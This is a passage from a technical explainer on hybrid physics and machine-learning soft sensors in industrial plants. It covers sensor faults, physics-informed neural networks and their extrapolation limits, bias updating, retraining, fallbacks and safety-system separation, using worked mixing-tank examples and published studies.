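∂y/∂x = ∂g/∂x + ∂f/∂x.

The learned part could not cancel the effect of a faulty reading without also cancelling that of a real change that gives the same reading. On the tissue machine, the mass balance divides the flow of fibre by the machine's speed. If the speed reading is 5% too low, the physical estimate for a 20-gram sheet is about 1 gram too high, and the learned part uses the same wrong speed. A scanner fault would also affect the gate, which would then favour whichever model matched the faulty scanner readings.

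A study of a nuclear reactor tested a related kind of model with faulty sensors. Riva (2025) and three co-authors used reduced-order models, which keep patterns from a detailed physical simulation instead of the equations themselves. The temperature throughout the reactor is a weighted sum of such patterns,

u(position, time) ≈ β₁ q₁ + β₂ q₂ + …,

and the current sensor readings determine the weights β. The test case was a simulated accident in a molten-salt reactor, in which the fuel stops circulating. There were 15 sensors, and one of them failed at the start with a constant shift and extra noise.

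A single bad sensor made the estimate worse throughout the reactor, not just nearby. One of the two methods tested adds local corrections from the sensors to a background from the simulation. Its error grew about a thousandfold, but removing the bad reading restored almost all of its accuracy. The other method ties each sensor to a particular pattern, so removing the bad sensor also removed its pattern. If that sensor was one of the first nine, the temperature estimate remained poor.

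Replacing the bad reading worked better than removing it. The team placed extra sensors outside the core, where radiation is less likely to damage them, and trained a Gaussian process to predict each core sensor's reading from the readings outside. When the predicted value replaced the faulty one, both methods were about as accurate as with healthy sensors. Comparing each reading with its predicted value also identified 99% of the faulty sensors, although one alarm in ten was false.

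The protection came from the additional sensors, not from the physical patterns alone. The Gaussian process was also trained and tested on the same simulated accident, so its predictions might be wrong in a different one. Riva and colleagues call the literature on such models with faulty sensors "quite scarce".

Destro and colleagues combined the two kinds of model to raise alarms rather than to make predictions. A Kalman filter with physical equations estimates the plant's internal states x̂, some changing parameters p̂ and the values ŷ that the sensors should show. The monitor places these next to the actual inputs u and measurements y in one long row,

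z = [x̂, p̂, ŷ, u, y],

and applies principal component analysis to rows from normal operation. An alarm follows when T² or the squared prediction error stays above its limit for several readings. On two simulated plants, one making polyester and the other penicillin, this detected and diagnosed faults better than conventional monitors did, even though the filter's equations were simpler than those of the simulated plants.

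Such a monitor could catch the stuck meter, whose error the tank's filter attributed to the unmeasured inflow w. Since w would be one of the parameters in z, the monitor would detect its change from 0 to 2. Distinguishing a broken meter from a real leak into the tank would still require other evidence.

A hybrid's two parts can also check each other if they read different sensors. Suppose the energy balance, now with the correct heat loss, uses the tank's flow meters, while a learned model uses the speed of the hot-water pump. When the hot-water meter sticks at 10 and the real flow is 12, the balance gives 49.5 °C and the learned model gives about 52.3 °C. The 2.8-degree gap warns the operator, who can act before the technician's next measurement. If both parts read the flow meter, both give 49.5 °C and the operator gets no warning.

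## Hybrid models that use physics only in training

The hybrids described so far evaluate physical equations every time they make a prediction. An engineer can instead use the equations only to train a learned model, which then runs without them. This helps when a detailed simulator is too slow to run inside a controller. The engineer can add a training penalty for predictions that violate an equation, or use a physical model to generate extra training data.

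### A penalty for breaking an equation

A physics-informed neural network (PINN) is a network trained with such a penalty. In the form that Kumar gives, leaving out a term for known boundary values, training minimises

L = (1/N) Σ [f(xᵢ) − yᵢ]² + λ (1/M) Σ R(zⱼ)².

The first sum compares the network's output f with N measurements. The second sum covers M chosen points zⱼ, called collocation points. R is how far the output is from satisfying the equation at each of these points, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. Collocation points need no measurements, so an engineer can place them in states where the plant has never run.

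For the mixing tank, the energy balance gives

R = F1 (80 − T) − F2 (T − 20) = (F1 + F2)(T_balance − T),

where T is the network's output and T_balance is the balance's own answer. The penalty therefore has the same effect as adding an artificial record at each collocation point, with the balance's answer as the temperature.

The network also learns any errors in the balance. If the tank loses 0.7 kilowatts to the room, the technician's records show 49.5 °C at the usual flows, but the balance, which omits heat loss, gives 50 °C. If the records and the penalty have equal weight there, the network predicts 49.75 °C. There are no records with both flows at 1 litre a minute, so the network learns 50 °C from the penalty alone, although the true temperature is 45 °C.

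Many physical laws describe rates of change instead of values. For these laws, the penalty uses the slope of the network's output, which software can calculate exactly.

### Beyond the last collocation point

Fink and colleagues list extrapolation beyond observed regimes as an advantage of PINNs. *VERaiPHY* (2026), a guide to validating AI in physics, says more cautiously that PINNs can extrapolate "in principle" and that users should always validate this extrapolation.

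Training reduces the physics penalty only at the points it samples, as *On the Generalization of PINNs outside the training domain* (2023) explains. *BEACONS* (2026) adds that infinitely many functions agree inside any region and differ outside it. A good fit inside the region therefore can't guarantee that the network has found the right function.

Kumar tested this on a weight bouncing on a spring and slowed by friction. The network had ten measurements from the first 0.36 seconds and 30 collocation points spread over the first second. Without the penalty, it fitted the measurements but went wrong between them. Adding the penalty made it follow the true motion for the whole second, well past the last measurement. It then drifted and had lost the oscillation by two seconds.

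The penalty extended the model beyond its data, but only as far as the collocation points. A conventional solver would have continued past them, because it uses the equation to calculate each new position from the previous one. The trained network only evaluates a formula at the time it is given.

How badly a PINN fails outside its training region depends on the equation. Fesser, Qiu and D'Amico-Wong (2023), in *Understanding and Mitigating Extrapolation Failures in Physics-Informed Neural Networks*, trained networks on the first half of a time period and tested them on the second half. The predictions stayed close to the true solution for two equations that describe diffusion, but the errors were much larger for the Burgers and Allen–Cahn equations, which are standard nonlinear test problems. In all four cases the error grew exponentially beyond the training period. Once a network fitted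 that period, more layers, longer training or more collocation points within it made no difference.

Fesser and colleagues looked for the cause by splitting each solution into waves of different lengths. In the diffusion problems, the waves shrank but their proportions stayed the same. In the two harder problems, the proportions shifted over time, and the networks did not predict the shift. Training first on a wider family of related equations cut the extrapolation error by up to 82%.

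*The Machine Learning Approach to Moment Closure Relations for Plasma* (2025) describes a PINN that was trained on the early part of a simulation and correctly predicted how plasma waves faded later. That problem had only one spatial dimension, and according to the review, complex or rapidly varying behaviour will probably be harder.

A PINN can also be slower than the solver it replaces. In Kumar's test on a one-dimensional wave, training took 582 seconds, while a conventional solver finished in 6 milliseconds and was more accurate. Changing the starting conditions would have required retraining the PINN.

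### A heated rod, forward and backward in time

Yadav, Dubey and colleagues (2026), in *Development and Validation of a Physics-Guided Machine Learning Extrapolation Framework*, measured extrapolation on a problem with a known exact answer. A metre-long rod starts at 20 °C, and one end suddenly goes to 80 °C. They trained the models on data from 100 to 900 seconds after the change, then tested them on earlier and later times.

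The study compared an LSTM, which had no physical equation, with a PINN, and modified both. The modified LSTM uses the square root of time as its input, because the depth that heat reaches in the rod grows in proportion to it. It also gives extra weight to errors near the ends and moves only part of the way to each new prediction, so that errors build up more slowly. The modified PINN uses the logarithm of time and a formula that fixes the temperatures at both ends exactly.

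The table gives the mean absolute error along the rod, converted to degrees. A dash means that the paper gives no figure.

| Time after heating | LSTM | Modified LSTM | PINN | Modified PINN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75 s | – | 0.38 | – | 0.43 |
| 85 s | – | 0.31 | – | 0.10 |
| 90 s | 1.43 | 0.36 | 3.53 | 0.06 |
| 910 s | 0.63 | 0.23 | 1.70 | 0.06 |
| 950 s | – | 0.41 | – | – |
| 1,200 s | – | 0.95 | – | – |

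The ordinary PINN was less accurate than the ordinary LSTM in both directions, even though its training included the heat equation. Both models improved greatly with the modifications, but the team made several changes at once, so the results don't show how much each change contributed.

Yadav and colleagues conclude that going backward in time is harder than going forward. Diffusion smooths out temperature differences, so a small error shrinks going forward and grows going backward. An error that repeats every 10 centimetres along the rod would grow 2.7-fold from 100 seconds back to 75 seconds.

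The ordinary models' errors were more than twice as large 10 seconds before the training period as 10 seconds after it. This comparison exaggerates the difference, because 10 seconds is a tenth of the elapsed time at the early end and only about a hundredth at the late end. Further outside the training period, the modified LSTM had a higher average error at 1,200 seconds than at 75, but more of the rod has warmed up by then, which leaves more room for error. The R² score, which allows for this, was almost the same at both times (0.985 and 0.980), though it fell to 0.964 at 60 seconds.

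The modified PINN's excellent results at early times are weaker evidence of extrapolation than they seem, because its collocation points also covered the period before 100 seconds and its training included the rod's starting temperature. The tests at 75 to 90 seconds therefore lie between a known starting state and the first training data. Even so, the model's error was about seven times larger at 75 seconds than at 90.

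The team also describes using the exact solution outside the training period to adjust the extrapolation settings. A plant engineer would not have that solution. The method could still help develop a model on a solvable problem before applying it to a similar one without a known solution.

### Simulated records for missing states

The other way to use physics in training is to run a physical model at operating points missing from the plant's records and add the results to the training data. Any learned model can use such data, including a tree ensemble. A decision tree trained on data simulated from the tank's balance, up to a hot flow of 40 litres a minute, would predict about 68 °C at that flow, instead of the 52.7 °C it would predict from the technician's records alone. At higher flows, its prediction would stay at about 68 °C.

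Simulated data can also separate inputs that always move together in the plant. When a controller keeps the hot and cold flows equal, the records don't show whether more hot water makes the tank hotter. A simulated record with a hot flow of 12, a cold flow of 8 and a temperature of 56 °C supplies that information without disturbing production.

Engineers often train the network in two stages. They first *pretrain* it on a large simulated dataset, then *fine-tune* it on the much smaller set of plant records, usually with small weight adjustments so that it keeps most of what it learned from the simulator.

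Suppose a network learns the tank's balance without heat loss at flows from 1 to 40, and fine-tuning on the technician's records then lowers all its predictions by 0.5 °C. Its errors are almost the same as those of the parallel hybrid, which was accurate at a hot flow of 40 but more than 4 °C too high when both flows were 1.

The real result could be better or worse, because fine-tuning changes weights that also affect predictions for conditions far from those in the plant records. Fink and colleagues list the simulator's accuracy as a limit on this approach, along with "negative transfer", in which the simulated data make the model worse on the real system.

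### A soft sensor for a refinery

*A Hybrid Data-Driven Approach for the Optimization of an Industrial Alkylation Unit* (Fáber, Ľubušký and Paulen, 2026) reports both a gain and a clear failure with simulated data. An alkylation unit combines isobutane with other light hydrocarbons to make high-octane fuel. At the Slovnaft refinery in Bratislava, the online analyser that measures isobutane in a recycled stream is unreliable, and accurate laboratory results are scarce.

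The team built a simplified physical model of the unit and ran it at 5,000 steady operating points. They trained a linear regression and a small neural network to reproduce its results from six inputs, then applied both to the plant's readings. Finally, they trained a Gaussian process to correct each model's estimates, using the difference between those estimates and the laboratory results.

The table gives root-mean-square errors on test data, in scaled units.

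| Model | Error against the simulator | Error against the laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| Online analyser | – | 0.556 |
| Gaussian process trained on laboratory data only | – | 0.474 |
| Linear model of the simulator | 0.188 | 0.474 |
| Linear model with correction | – | 0.383 |
| Neural network model of the simulator | 0.013 | 1.330 |
| Neural network with correction | – | 0.613 |

The corrected linear model had a 31% lower error than the analyser and a 19% lower error than the Gaussian process that used only laboratory data. The second comparison is a better measure of what the simulated data added.

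The neural network reproduced the simulator about 15 times more accurately than the linear model did, but its error on the plant was more than twice the analyser's. Testing the models only against the simulator would have led to choosing the wrong one. Fáber and colleagues suggest that the network learned details of the simulator that don't exist in the real unit. The correction more than halved the network's error on the plant, but the network was still less accurate than the analyser.

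The evidence for the 19% gain is thin because the study had only 18 laboratory samples, about seven of them for testing. An error estimated from seven samples is uncertain by roughly a quarter, so the gain could be due to chance. The neural network's failure is too large to be easily explained by chance. The training and test samples also alternated, so the study doesn't show how the soft sensor would perform in a new operating state.

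### Air separation with a digital twin

An air separation unit cools air until it liquefies and distils it into oxygen, nitrogen and argon. In *Enhancing Extrapolation Capabilities of a Data-Driven Prediction Model*, Blum, Pottmann and colleagues (2024) proposed training a neural network for such a plant on historical records and on data from a digital twin, a detailed simulation of that plant. The twin would cover operating conditions where the plant had little or no data, so a new plant could have a usable model much sooner.

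They expected the combined data to improve predictions most in those areas, and planned to test whether the model's uncertainty improved too. Their conference abstract gives no results, but they warn in it that the twin has to match the plant closely and that measurement errors at the plant can create a mismatch. The same group published a full journal article on the subject, *Improving extrapolation capabilities of a data-driven prediction model* (Krespach, Blum and colleagues, 2024).

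*Data-Driven Nonlinear Model Predictive Control for Air Separation Units*, a later paper by the group (Krespach, Blum and colleagues, 2026), describes two controllers that use neural networks to predict the plant's behaviour. One runs a working plant that switches between making mainly liquid products and making only gas. Over 13 days, it met all the reported purity requirements in both modes. But its network was trained only on historical data, which Krespach and colleagues say had to include both modes. Its success is therefore evidence that the plant's data had good coverage, not that a network trained with a twin can extrapolate.

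The team trained the other controller's network on data from a digital twin and tested it on the same twin. The controller kept the products within specification even when the plant's load dropped to half and rose again. This is a useful test of the controller, but it can't reveal errors from the twin, because the training data and the test share them.

### Checking the finished model

A hybrid that calculates the tank's energy balance at prediction time can't return a temperature above 80 °C from positive flow readings. A network that only trained on the balance has no such limit, unless its structure contains one. Suppose it learned the balance perfectly up to a hot flow of 40 litres a minute, with the cold flow at 10, and continues in a straight line from there. If the hot-water meter fails and reads 100, the network gives

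68 + 0.24 × 60 = 82.4 °C,

which is hotter than the hot inlet, so the plant needs a separate check to reject it. The balance's answer to the same reading was 74.5 °C, also far from the true 50 °C but physically possible.

An engineer can use the equation from the training penalty as a more sensitive check, calculating R for each new prediction and raising an alarm when it is too large. For the tank, dividing R by the total flow gives the gap between the network and the balance, here 7.9 °C. This equation is so simple that the plant might as well use the balance itself. The check is more useful when an equation is slow to solve but quick to test. In the experiments by Fesser and colleagues, R grew along with the error outside the training period, so it could have served as a warning without any true values.

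A small R doesn't prove a prediction is right, though. A weight at rest satisfies the equation for Kumar's spring exactly, so a network that wrongly predicted no motion would pass the check. The tank's stuck meter would also pass, because the false reading and the estimate based on it satisfy the balance. The plant would still need the outlet meter to detect that fault.

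## How plants check, update and replace a learned model in operation

When the outlet meter shows that the tank's hot-water meter has stuck, the plant still needs a temperature estimate. In a running plant, each new set of readings goes through roughly these steps:

1. A program checks the inputs for missing, frozen or impossible values. It may also run the novelty and balance checks described earlier.
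2. If a reading is bad and there is another source for it, the program replaces it.
3. The model calculates the estimate.
4. The program corrects the estimate using recent laboratory results.
5. The estimate goes to a controller or an operator. If it has failed a check, a fallback takes over.

A poor choice in step 2 can create a new fault. Repeating the last valid reading makes a dead sensor look like a stuck one, but a time limit keeps the error small. If the hot flow rarely changes by more than 0.2 litres a minute in ten minutes, holding the old value for that long will rarely add more than 0.3 °C of error to the regression line's prediction. After that, the plant needs a substitute calculated from other readings, such as the outlet flow minus the cold flow.

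When a soft sensor's estimate differs from the laboratory result, engineers usually check its inputs first, according to Lawrence and colleagues. They look for failed sensors, transmission problems and plant upsets, and change the model only if the inputs are good. This order matters because correcting or retraining the model can hide a faulty input.

### Bias updating

Bias updating adds a constant b to the model's output and adjusts it after each laboratory result:

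corrected estimate = F(x) + b,

new b = K [y_lab − F(x_s)] + (1 − K) × old b.

Here y_lab is the laboratory result, x_s is the set of readings at the moment of sampling, and K is a number between 0 and 1. Rockwell Automation's *Lab Bias Tab*, a manual page for control software, gives the same weighted average and calls K a "belief factor". The consultant Myke King, in *Practical Process Control Part 22*, says K is usually about 0.35. At that value, six laboratory results remove 92% of a constant error.

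A small K limits the random error that each sample adds. With K = 1, the method subtracts the model's error at the last sample from its current error. If the two errors are independent and each has variance s², the result has variance 2s². Quelhas and Pinto derive this doubling in *Soft sensor models* and show the effect on a simulated refinery column, where updating centred the errors on zero but spread them more widely. With K = 0.35, the variance rises by about 21%, including the effect of earlier samples that remains in b.

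However, errors are often not independent. If the correlation between the error at the last sample and the error now is r, full updating gives a variance of 2(1 − r)s². This reduces the variance only when r is above 0.5, which requires disturbances that outlast the wait for the next sample. The data in *Data-based Design of Inferential Sensors for Petrochemical Industry* for the Slovak refinery's cracking unit contain 181 laboratory results from more than two years, an average of at most one every four days.

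King recommends plotting the running total of the differences between laboratory results and model predictions, which better separates a lasting error from random ones. Random errors give a noisy but level line, while a constant error gives a slope, and the slope is the correction to apply. Maloney's *Automatic inferential bias adjustment* describes a plant with five digestion units that already corrected its soft sensor whenever such a total passed a fixed limit. In simulations, tying the limit to the normal variation of the process reduced the average error across the five units.

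The laboratory comparison can be wrong too. King notes that laboratory systems often record the scheduled sampling time instead of the actual one. If the tank is warming by 3 °C an hour and the recorded time is 20 minutes off, the comparison produces a false bias of 1 °C. *Data Quality Over Quantity* describes two common precautions: an operator accepts or rejects each comparison, and a filter applies the correction gradually so that it doesn't disturb the controller.

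### How the correction hides a broken sensor

Suppose the hot-water meter drifts upwards by 0.1 litres a minute every shift, which raises the regression line's estimate by 0.15 °C. The technician measures the outlet once a shift and K is 0.35. Just before each new measurement, the corrected estimate settles at

0.15 / 0.35 ≈ 0.43 °C

above the true temperature, however far the meter has drifted. After ten days, the meter reads 3 litres a minute too high and the uncorrected line is 4.5 °C too high. The corrected estimate is still within half a degree, an error that is easy to blame on the thermometer. The drift is now visible only in b, which has reached about −4.2 °C.

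In this example the correction works because an offset in one input of a linear model causes the same output error at every flow. But anyone who uses the flow reading for another purpose still gets the wrong value. And when a technician recalibrates the meter, the soft sensor reads 4.2 °C too low, and it takes five more measurements to bring the error below half a degree. Whoever repairs a sensor should therefore also reset the bias.

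If the meter is stuck, the correction can make the estimate worse. When the meter is stuck at 10 and the real flow is 12, the line's estimate is 2.7 °C too low, so full updating sets b to +2.7 °C. When the flow later falls to 8, the tank is at 46.7 °C but the corrected estimate is still 52.7 °C. The error is 6 °C, compared with 3.3 °C without the correction. According to Quelhas and Pinto, a constant can replace a missing effect only if that effect adds the same amount at every operating point.

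All of this applies whether F is learned or physical. Updating the bias of an energy balance hides meter drift in the same way.

Limiting b is a simple defence, and Rockwell Automation's software has settings for its minimum and maximum. The refinery study counted how often each soft sensor would have needed a correction, and reported that operators have more trust in sensors that need fewer. Repeated corrections in the same direction are a good reason to inspect the instruments.

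### Retraining on faulty data

Retraining can follow changes that a constant cannot, such as a new slope, but it can also learn the fault. Suppose the hot-water meter reads 2 litres a minute too high while the technician collects new records. A regression on them gives

T = 32 + 1.5 F1,

which is accurate for as long as the meter stays broken. Once somebody repairs it, every estimate is 3 degrees too low. If the engineer has also refitted the novelty check to the new records, the faulty readings count as normal and the repaired ones may raise an alarm.

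A network retrained on recent data may also become less accurate in operating states it learned earlier, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. A team can check for this by keeping records from each operating state and testing every new version on all of them before replacing the old one.

Zong and colleagues propose correcting the validated model's output while leaving the model itself unchanged. Their system, ROAM, uses a large language model to help determine whether an error comes from a biased measurement, a change of load or one of several other causes, then applies a limited correction. If the evidence conflicts or the plant is too far from known states, ROAM shrinks the correction or returns to the original model. This fallback prevents a bad correction, but it doesn't help if the original model is receiving a faulty reading.

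### Updating a failed model at a power plant

*From Drift to Adaptation to the failed ML model* (Ashraf, Ansar and colleagues, 2026) compares three ways to retrain a neural network on data from a 660-megawatt thermal power plant. The network used six temperatures and two oxygen readings to estimate the drop in exhaust-gas pressure across the air preheater, where hot exhaust warms the incoming air.

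The team trained one network on two 5-day batches of data from January and another on two 8-day batches. They then ran both on later data and set an update to start once the daily error exceeded twice the original test error three times in a row. Both networks crossed that limit between 7 and 10 April. By then the correlations between the variables had changed, and the interval between readings had fallen from 10 minutes to 8.

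Each update used the batch in which the network failed and the one before it. *Last-layer* retraining adjusted only the weights closest to the output, *all-layer* retraining adjusted every weight, and the *ensemble* method combined several networks. The table gives the root-mean-square errors on the remaining April data, apparently in scaled units.

| Method | 5-day batches | 8-day batches |
|---|---|---|
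| Original network, January test data | 0.0381 | 0.0385 |
| Last layer | 0.0400 | 0.0537 |
| All layers | 0.0674 | 0.0384 |
| Ensemble | 0.0564 | 0.0652 |

The paper's figures for 5-day batches contradict its conclusion that the ensemble was best. Last-layer retraining had a 29% lower error than the ensemble, and its average absolute error was lower too. For 8-day batches, all-layer retraining was clearly best, as the paper says. A plausible explanation is that adjusting every weight needs more data, but one failure at one plant can't establish that.

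In each column, the best method brought the error back to about its January level, so retraining can work well. The wrong method left the error 40 to 70% higher than the best one did. The study did not include bias updating, so it doesn't show whether adding a single constant to the predictions would have worked nearly as well.

The rule needed several days of errors even though the plant measures this pressure drop continuously, so the true value was available for every prediction. With one laboratory result every four days, the same rule would take much longer. The rule also responds only to the size of the error, so a drifting temperature sensor could have triggered the same update, and the network would then have learned the drift.

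The study replayed stored data rather than running the updated networks in the plant. Evidence about how such models perform in daily use is less precise. *Data Quality Over Quantity* says that soft sensors often fail to provide lasting value after commissioning. The survey by Lawrence and colleagues counts publications, so it can't provide a failure rate for working plants.

### What each fallback needs

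If the plant can't repair the input or the model in time, something else has to take over.

| Fallback | What it needs | Example of how it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Physical model | Inputs other than the faulty one, and up-to-date parameters | The energy balance uses the same stuck meter |
| Simpler controller | Working direct measurements and tested settings | A controller that keeps the two flows equal also needs the hot-water meter |
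| Operator | A clear alarm, enough time, other instruments and practice | The operator sees only the wrong estimate |

If the tank's hot-water meter sticks, the energy balance is a useful fallback only once the outlet meter supplies the missing flow. If the problem is instead a hot flow of 40 litres a minute and all the meters work, the balance can take over immediately. The right fallback therefore depends on whether the fault is in the input or the model, and an alarm on the estimate alone doesn't show which.

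Operators who rarely take over from a model can lose the ability to do so. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), by the US cybersecurity agency CISA, other US agencies and partners in six other countries, warns that heavy reliance on AI can erode manual skills. It recommends training staff to check a model's output against other evidence, such as separate vibration or temperature sensors and their own senses.

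### The risks of switching

Two models rarely agree exactly, so switching between them causes a jump in the estimate. At the tank's usual flows, the energy balance without heat loss gives a temperature half a degree higher than the regression line does. A controller with a gain of 1.5 °C per litre a minute would respond by cutting the hot flow by a third of a litre a minute, although nothing in the tank had changed. *Data-Based Design of Multi-Model Inferential Sensors* (2023) warns that such jumps can cause stability problems in advanced controllers.

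An engineer can spread the jump over several minutes, but the controller keeps using part of the bad estimate during that time. If a reading hovers around the alarm limit, the plant may switch back and forth. Requiring the reading to stay well inside the limit for a while before switching back prevents most of this switching.

The switch also has to come early enough for the fallback to work. Suppose the outlet must stay below 65 °C, the temperature is rising by 1 °C a minute and the fallback needs five minutes to stop the rise. Switching at 64 °C would be too late. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024) makes it a condition of monitoring changing processes that a safe state can still be reached when the monitor acts. It is identical to ISO/IEC TR 5469, an international technical report.

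### Why the safety system must be separate

A safety system shuts equipment down when normal control has failed, so it must not fail for the same reason. Suppose a shutdown at 65 °C used the soft sensor's estimate. If the hot-water meter stuck at 10 while the real flow rose to 40, the tank would reach 68 °C, the estimate would stay at 50 °C and the shutdown would never happen. An energy balance that used the same meter would fail in the same way. A separate thermometer that closes the hot-water valve directly would work.

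A small overlap can remove most of the protection. Suppose control fails dangerously once in ten years and the safety system fails to respond one time in 100. If the failures are independent, both fail together about once in 1,000 years. If a shared sensor causes a tenth of the control failures and also disables the safety system, the rate is

0.1 × (0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 1) ≈ 0.011 a year,

or about once in 90 years. Separation alone isn't enough, though. Texas City had a separate high-level alarm, and it failed to sound.

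### What official guidance asks for

CISA and its partners published their principles on 3 December 2025. The principles are voluntary, and they ask owners of critical infrastructure to:

- keep a way to revert to conventional automation or manual control for any process that uses AI
- set thresholds for returning to non-AI systems
- log the inputs and outputs of AI components
- limit active control by AI without a human in the loop
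- include AI failures, and ways to bypass or replace the AI, in safety and incident procedures.

They let each owner set the thresholds. They also say that large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these settings. ROAM corrects quality estimates, so it would conflict with this advice only if a safety decision depended on those estimates.

ISO/IEC TR 5469 describes design measures, including conventional back-up functions, monitors that trigger a switch, and redundancy with different kinds of sensor. Its example classification permits learning during operation only if the AI is separated well enough from a safety function to have no effect on it. Even if the AI only changes how often the safety system has to act, all learning must take place offline. The report's reason is that continuous learning moves the model away from the behaviour that engineers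 tested. Under this classification, a soft sensor in an ordinary control loop might not be allowed to retrain itself.

TR 5469 sets no requirements, but a planned successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, will. Its first part will include requirements for conventional safety functions that protect a system using AI, according to *Artificial intelligence*, the project page of the German standards body DIN. The third part, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*, will give examples. It was still a committee draft when its comment period closed on 11 April 2026.
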